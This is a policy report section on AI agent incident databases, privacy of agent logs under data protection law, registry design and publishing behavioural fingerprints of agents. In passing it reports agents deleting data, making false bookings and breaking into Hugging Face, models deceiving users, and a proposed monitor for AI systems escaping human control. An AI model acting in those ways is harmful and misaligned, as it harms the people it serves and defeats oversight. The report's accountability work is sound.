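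Each record has separate fields for two facts that people often confuse: whether anyone suffered harm or a researcher only showed that harm was possible, and whether the agent acted, was the target of an attack, or gave a person bad advice. Other fields cover how independently the agent was working, what triggered the event, which safeguards were in place and how the problem was discovered.

In 336 records, a generative AI agent took the action itself, and 81 of those events (24%) caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the 24% as the risk of using an agent, because it largely reflects who publishes. The share rose to 40% when they removed the ten websites that supplied the most records.

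In 34 of the 81 harmful events (42%), the agent deleted data, published something or made some other mistake with no attacker involved. This supports the case for registering honest businesses, since such accidents can happen to deployers who would comply. But the collection counts a small mishap and a large campaign as one record each, so it can't show what share of the total damage accidents cause.

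It also has large gaps. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how well the safeguards worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. A planned independent process for correcting records was not yet running when they completed the collection, so a company had no independent way to dispute its record.

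| Collection | What it contains | Main limitation for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Publicly disclosed events involving agents, each with a source and quotation | Little information on tools and safeguards |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm from any kind of AI, grouped by incident | Details about the agent are optional |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Groups of news stories about actual and potential harm, with severity and location | No explicit fields for how an agent failed |
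| Loss of Control Observatory | AI conversations that users have posted online | Only behaviour that users noticed and shared |

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are better for following AI harm in general than for tracing an incident to a particular agent. A researcher could use the OECD's monitor to compare the severity of reported incidents between countries, but the news stories it draws on rarely mention the version of an agent's harness.

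The Loss of Control Observatory has collected hundreds of incidents from posted conversations, so it can detect problems that never become news. Bollinger and colleagues rate such conversations as highly valuable for detection and incident database reports as only moderately valuable. The Observatory's count can't be compared with the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, because a conversation in which a model deceives its user may involve no tools and cause no measurable loss.

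The two hundred false bookings might not appear in any of these collections unless the hotel, Example Travel or a journalist published something about them. A registry could fill that gap by requiring deployers to report incidents above a certain loss and by accepting reports from the people harmed. Each report should include the agent's identifier and the version of its registry entry at the time of the incident. An analyst could then look up the agent's model, harness, tools and permissions, which public accounts often leave out.

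## Privacy, secrecy and control of the records

Investigators would like every incident report to include the agent's identifier and a full log of its actions. But when an agent books travel for a customer, its log also records her travel plans. A registry's designers have to decide how much of this information should be stored, who may read it and who should run the registry.

### A week of signed requests

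Suppose Example Travel gives each customer's instance one permanent number and includes it in every request the agent signs. Here is an invented week for one customer.

| Day | Business | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Airline | One seat to Lisbon, arriving on Tuesday and returning on Friday |
| Monday | Hotel beside a cancer hospital in Lisbon | A single room for three nights |
| Wednesday | The same hotel | Five more nights and a second bed |
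| Thursday | The same airline | Cancel Friday's return flight; ask about wheelchair assistance |
| Friday | Hotel in Rome | Cancel a weekend for two, booked in May |
| Sunday | A second airline | Price of the next seat from Dublin to Lisbon |

Each business learns only a little. If they pooled their records by instance number, or sold them to the same data broker, they could infer that the customer or someone close to her is seriously ill, that a relative is about to join her, and that her home may be empty. The second airline could raise its price for a passenger who has to travel. The inference could also be wrong, since she might be a nurse on a training course, and she would have no chance to correct it.

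The permanent instance number makes this pooling possible. The entry number EX-0417 wouldn't, because all ten thousand customers share it. A hobbyist who registers her own agent lacks that protection, because her entry number refers only to her. One of Estonia's planned codes would also refer to one person.

The records also cover people who never used the agent. The most detailed official guidance on this is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published in February 2026 by the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. The AEPD says an agent's logs hold information about its users and the people it deals with, and could even include people whose data it had no reason to process. Together with the agent's memory, the logs can be used to build detailed behavioural profiles of people such as a company's employees. Signature databases have a similar problem.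 To measure how often a fingerprint wrongly matches people, the airline had to record 5,000 human visits, including how the visitors typed and moved the mouse.

### When a record is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A person counts as identifiable if anyone has a means of identifying them and is reasonably likely to use it. An online identifier can be personal data even if it contains no name.

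Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show how this might apply to agents. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that a visitor's dynamic IP address was personal data for a website that could legally obtain the visitor's name from the internet provider. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. A customer's instance number is therefore personal data for Example Travel, but it may not be for a hotel that sees only a price search. If the registry creates a legal way to trace the number to the customer's name, however, *Breyer* suggests that it may become personal data for the hotel too.

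| Record | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|
| EX-0417, with the company's name and the harness version | Usually not, because it describes a company and its software |
| The name or direct phone number of the head of online sales | Yes |
| A hobbyist's or sole trader's entry | Yes |
| A customer's instance number | Yes for Example Travel; for a hotel, it depends on whether the hotel can identify her |
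| Example Travel's session log | Yes, and often about other people as well |
| The averages stored in FP-0093 | Usually not |
| The recordings behind FP-0093 | Yes, while the airline can link them to bookings |

According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, the AEPD considers that a service falls outside data protection law if an agent only retrieves non-personal data from it and the service can't identify any user. A hotel that answers anonymous price searches could meet that description, but might not if every search came with a permanent customer number. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen counts the distinction between personal and non-personal data among the legal assumptions that agents challenge.

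Data protection authorities have issued several statements on agents since late 2025, mostly about how companies use them. In January 2026 the ICO, the UK's authority, warned in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents may infer sensitive facts that have extra legal protection, such as a person's health, even when their task doesn't require it. The ICO also holds organisations responsible for what their agents do with personal information. According to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, pointed to memory that lasts beyond a single task, which makes an agent more likely to keep and use personal data unexpectedly.

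Several technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents could read. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that they have now committed not to. The statement adds that people who write to the user of such an agent are unlikely to know that the agent exists. Companies would be equally tempted to train models on a shared store of agents' logs, so its rules should forbid that use from the start.

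International coordination is at an early stage. In December 2025, the G7 countries' privacy authorities committed to joint projects that included AI agents (MLex, 2025). After their meeting in June 2026, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) named several problems, including complex supply chains and reduced human involvement, but promised only to keep sharing information.

### On what basis, and for how long

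The GDPR requires anyone who keeps personal data to have one of six legal grounds. If a law required Example Travel to register, the company could rely on that legal obligation, and a state registry could rely on its public task. The operator of a private signature database would probably rely on legitimate interest, and would have to show that it needs the data and that the effect on the people concerned doesn't outweigh the benefit. The AEPD accepts this ground for necessary and proportionate cybersecurity work. Consent would work badly because a fraudster could withdraw it.

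A shared list of suspected fraudsters could breach the GDPR, which restricts records of criminal offences mainly to official authorities and to uses that a law specifically permits. A private database could safely record that a software version makes repeated bookings, but recording that a named hobbyist committed fraud could be unlawful.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage periods. It requires organisations to delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it for its purpose. Hong Kong's privacy authority, the PCPD, recommends maximum retention periods for agents in guidance summarised in the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026). Neither the GDPR nor that recommendation tells a hotel how many days to choose. These periods would be a reasonable start:

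| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed price searches | 7 days | Long enough to notice an attack, and nobody has bought anything |
| Signed bookings and their session logs | 120 days after the stay | Cardholders often have about that long to dispute a payment |
| Logs of a high-risk agent | At least six months | The EU AI Act sets this minimum for deployers of high-risk systems |
| Recordings behind a fingerprint | Until it expires, then only without links to bookings | Analysts can still recalculate the profile |
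| Old versions of a company's entry | Several years | Court cases are slow, and the entry contains little personal data |

When someone reports an incident, the companies should stop deleting the sessions that might be involved and carry on deleting the rest.

The AEPD's advice conflicts with one method of tracing agents. When several activities share a component such as a language model, the authority recommends that the component log each request's origin and type, but not its content. Chocron and colleagues' method, however, relies on model providers searching their logs for distinctive content. If providers kept no content, investigators would have to trust the deployer's log. As a compromise, providers could keep the content encrypted for a week or two and search it only for a documented incident. Some incidents would surface after the content had been deleted, but providers wouldn't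 build up years of private conversations.

### Four ways to reveal less

Example Travel could start by giving its customer a different number on each website. Its software would combine a secret key *k*, her customer number *c* and the website's domain *d* in a one-way function:

site number = *H*(*k*, *c*, *d*)

The Lisbon hotel would see the same number each time she returned, so it could block her if she abused the service. The hotel in Rome would see an unrelated number. If either complained, Example Travel could recalculate the numbers and find her. The AEPD suggests one-time tokens for outside services, so that even the same hotel couldn't link two of her visits.

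Separate numbers make some fraud harder to notice. If a fraudster made 180 false bookings, three at each of 60 hotels, no hotel would see more than three. Only Example Travel could add them up, so it would have to watch for this itself. The privacy protection is most useful for searches. It largely ends when the customer books, because she gives both hotels her name and perhaps the same card. It does nothing for a hobbyist who signs requests under her own web domain, unless she uses a service that signs for many people.

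Selective disclosure would let her prove that her agent is registered and insured without giving her name:

1. The registry writes separate statements of her name, her address, her registration and her insurance.
2. It adds a long random number to each statement, computes a digest of the result and signs the list of digests.
3. Her agent sends the hotel the signed list, plus the statements about registration and insurance with their random numbers.
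4. The hotel computes those two digests, finds them in the list and checks the registry's signature.

The hotel can't read the other digests, and the random numbers stop it from guessing a likely name, computing the digest and checking for a match. But if the agent shows the same signed list everywhere, the list itself becomes a stable identifier. To avoid this, the registry can issue a batch of different lists for use once each, or the agent can use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing the signed record behind it. Both add work for a small hotel's software. Chan and colleagues also point out in "IDs for AI Systems" that it is difficult to stop somebody who has obtained a user's identity from passing it on.

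Checking whether an entry is still valid can undo some of this privacy. If a hotel checks an agent's entry with the registry before each payment, the registry's operator can see which businesses the agent deals with and when. Singh and colleagues say a registry shouldn't leak access patterns or relationships between organisations. The registry could instead publish a list of suspended entries every few minutes for hotels to download. A stolen key would then work until the next download, which is a minor drawback for most bookings.

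With tiered access, different readers see different parts of the same record:

| Reader | What they can see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | A company's name, its agent's purpose and status, the shutdown contact, most advisories | None |
| A business that the agent has contacted | The agent's permissions and proof of insurance | A signed request from that agent |
| A vetted security team | Current fingerprint profiles | Membership, and a log of every search |
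| A regulator or incident investigator | All versions, full test results and incident reports | A case number, with regular audits |
| A party with a court order | The customer's identity and session log | A judge's approval |

Somebody has to vet readers and look for misuse of the search logs. A security researcher in a country without a recognised professional body might wait weeks for access, even though she might be the first to notice an attack.

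The fourth protection is to have a third party hold the customer's identity and release it only on a legal order. Example Travel already does this in effect, because it knows its customers and the hotels don't. A separate holder is more useful for people who run their own agents, or if a deployer goes bankrupt and its records disappear. To reduce the risk of theft, the holder could split the key that decrypts the names among three organisations so that any two could restore it. Getting a name this way takes time, especially if the holder is in one country and the injured hotel in another, so investigators also need a way to stop the agent while they wait.

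### What happened to domain-name records

Until May 2018, anyone could use a lookup service called WHOIS to find the name, postal address, email address and phone number given by the owner of a .com domain. Security researchers used it to find websites registered by the same fraudster, and spammers used it to collect addresses.

Open access didn't make the records accurate. In 2010 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, checked a sample of about 1,400 domains for ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names. Only 23% of the records passed its strictest test of accuracy. Owners had a good reason to give false details, because accurate ones would put their home address on the internet.

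Just before the GDPR took effect, ICANN adopted an emergency policy that let domain sellers hide most contact details. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) that the share of domains whose owners couldn't be identified through WHOIS had risen from 24% to 86.5%. The 24% were domains registered through services that put their own details in place of the owner's.

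The GDPR doesn't protect information about companies as such, but many sellers of domain names found it easier to hide all registration records. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (Lu et al., 2021) found that more than 85% of large providers hid European records, and more than 60% also hid records from elsewhere. Interisle estimated that the industry was hiding perhaps five times as much as the law required.

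Investigators then had to ask each seller separately. ICANN opened a central request service in November 2023, but joining was voluntary for sellers, and they still decided each request themselves. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity goes further and requires member states to mandate verified records, publication of data that isn't personal, and an answer to legitimate requests within 72 hours.

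An agent registry can avoid much of this trouble by asking each applicant whether it is a company or an individual, then publishing companies' details by default and hiding individuals' details. Hiding home addresses might also make the records more accurate, because individuals would have one less reason to lie, although registry staff would still have to check the addresses.

A 72-hour limit is far too long when an agent needs to be stopped. At the average pace of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, one agent would take about 21,000 actions in that time. So the registry should forward an urgent request to a hobbyist immediately without revealing her name, much as domain sellers forward messages to owners whose names are hidden.

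### Who should run the records

| Operator | Access to information | Independence | Funding | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Can compel deployers by law | From industry, but not from the government | Taxes or compulsory fees | Weak without agreements between countries |
| Industry body | Fast access to members' data, none to outsiders' | Weak, because members judge themselves | Membership fees | Wherever its members operate |
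| Federation of registries | As good as each member's powers | No single controller, but weak members | Each member pays its own costs | Good, if members use the same format |
| Independent international monitor | Public and volunteered data | Strongest, if no donor dominates | Donations at first, uncertain later | International, but without legal powers |

A state agency is the best operator for a compulsory registry of businesses because it can penalise false entries, but its budget depends on politics. In April 2025, the US government's contract for running the CVE list of software flaws was about to expire, and CISA extended it only at the last moment, even though security teams worldwide used the list. Fees are a steadier source of funding than a government budget. ICANN charges domain sellers about 20 US cents per domain per year, and an agent registry could charge businesses in a similar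 way while letting individuals register free.

An industry body could collect fingerprints faster, because its members see the traffic and can use the results immediately. But it shouldn't also decide which competitors' agents to admit or how to describe a member's incident.

In a federation, each country or industry would keep its own records and answer the others' searches. A Portuguese hotel could look up an Irish deployer without a central copy of either country's records. The difficulty is that members would have to trust each other. Singh and colleagues write that operators in AGNTCY's distributed directory often restrict which other computers may exchange data with theirs. A federation of registries would need a similar rule, and a way to expel a member that sold its search logs or never checked its entries.

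Bollinger and colleagues propose the fourth option, an international monitor to detect AI systems that escape human control. It would also be a federation, but independent of AI developers and of any one country. It would work mainly from public information and reach confidential data through governments' AI safety institutes. They think it could start now with philanthropic money, and they consider sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step available.

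A philanthropic monitor could publish embarrassing findings about a large developer without losing its main customer. But Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public sources alone aren't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the best evidence. They rate unexpected connections between an AI system and outside servers as difficult to detect from public data, and much easier with a regulator's access. The monitor would also have no power to make Example Travel respond to its inquiries.

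The two kinds of record therefore need different operators. State agencies should run the registries of businesses and join them in a federation. Industry groups can exchange fingerprints under rules that a regulator approves. The independent monitor would be most useful for collecting indicators of serious misconduct and checking whether the agencies or industry groups are suppressing incidents.

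### Surveillance, theft, exclusion and trade secrets

A government could use the records to watch lawful activity, such as a journalist's trips to meet a source. Keeping session logs with deployers and requiring a court order for each search reduces this danger, because officials couldn't browse everyone's journeys. A European legal precedent is the Court of Justice's 2014 decision to strike down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. Court orders offer much less protection where judges routinely approve whatever the police request. In those places, the best protection is to collect less information, particularly by not requiring individuals to register.

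Thieves are harder to deter with legal rules. The AEPD reports that organisations told people in Spain about personal data breaches more than 200 million times in 2025, about four times per citizen. The ICO lists the concentration of personal information around assistant agents as a new risk.

Leaving the logs with deployers avoids the risk of losing them all in one breach, though it may not reduce the average amount of data stolen. Suppose 500 companies each hold 10,000 customers' logs and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a year. Thieves would obtain an average of 100,000 customers' logs a year. A central store with the same 2% risk would have the same average loss, but it would lose all five million customers' logs at once, about once every 50 years. Thieves would also find each customer's flights, loans and medical appointments already linked. This is a strong reason not to build a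 central store, even if its security is somewhat better than a small company's.

Small developers object that if websites admit only agents on a trusted list, such as the one in Senator Warner's draft, a two-person company might lose its customers while it waits for approval. Large companies could also lobby for tests that only they can afford. One solution is to separate registration from approval, so that anyone who supplies a verified name and a working contact gets an entry. A requirement to be "registered and insured" would still put small companies at a disadvantage, because insurance costs them proportionally more. Websites should ask for insurance only when an agent makes large payments, and the operator of any trusted list should publish its criteria, decision times and rejections.

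The EU's data protection bodies want registration to remain compulsory even for AI systems whose providers consider them not high-risk, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). They argue that registration supports public accountability. Their opinion concerns systems and providers, so it is compatible with keeping users out of the register.

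Companies also have legitimate secrets. A competitor could learn from Example Travel's entry which model it uses and how often it changes its harness, and an attacker could search the registry for every agent with a known weakness. The registry can keep the model and harness fields private and still use them to send advisories. But companies shouldn't be able to call every embarrassing fact a trade secret. The design of a test may deserve protection, but reporting that the agent made four wrong payments in 200 attempts doesn't reveal how it works. A regulator should decide disputed cases, because registry staff can't easily judge what a competitor would learn.

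### Whether to publish behavioural signatures

A small hotel can't afford to record dozens of agents, so it would benefit from free, public fingerprints. Publication also lets outside researchers find errors and helps a wrongly flagged company defend itself. But criminals can use the same database to avoid a match, frame Example Travel or choose an attack that suits a particular model.

For decades, antivirus companies have had to send their signatures to customers, and malware writers have bought the same scanners to test new programs before releasing them. The signatures still stop many old attacks and force criminals to spend time changing their programs. Agents are easier to change, since a deployer may only need to add random pauses or a new instruction.

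Restricting access to vetted security teams helps for a limited time. If 200 teams receive a fingerprint and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 15% in the first month and 87% within a year. FP-0093 was valid for less than a month, so it would probably have stayed secret for that long. Secrecy would be a poor way to protect an indicator of behaviour meant to last for years.

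The database's managers should therefore keep current fingerprint profiles within the vetted group but publish how they made each one, its error rates and its expiry date. They can usually publish indicators that still work when criminals know them. For example, a thief who knows that opening more than 20 passenger records triggers an alarm can open 20 at a time, but copying a list of 200 passengers would then take him ten tasks instead of one, which gives the airline more chances to notice. The airline could also vary the limit without announcing it.

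Publishing behavioural signatures can also harm honest customers. If any website can recognise the booking agent from its pauses and clicks, separate numbers and selective disclosure won't hide which company's agent a customer uses. A website might charge her more if it knows that this agent rarely compares prices. Data protection authorities can punish a company that misuses personal data this way, but they first have to discover the misuse.
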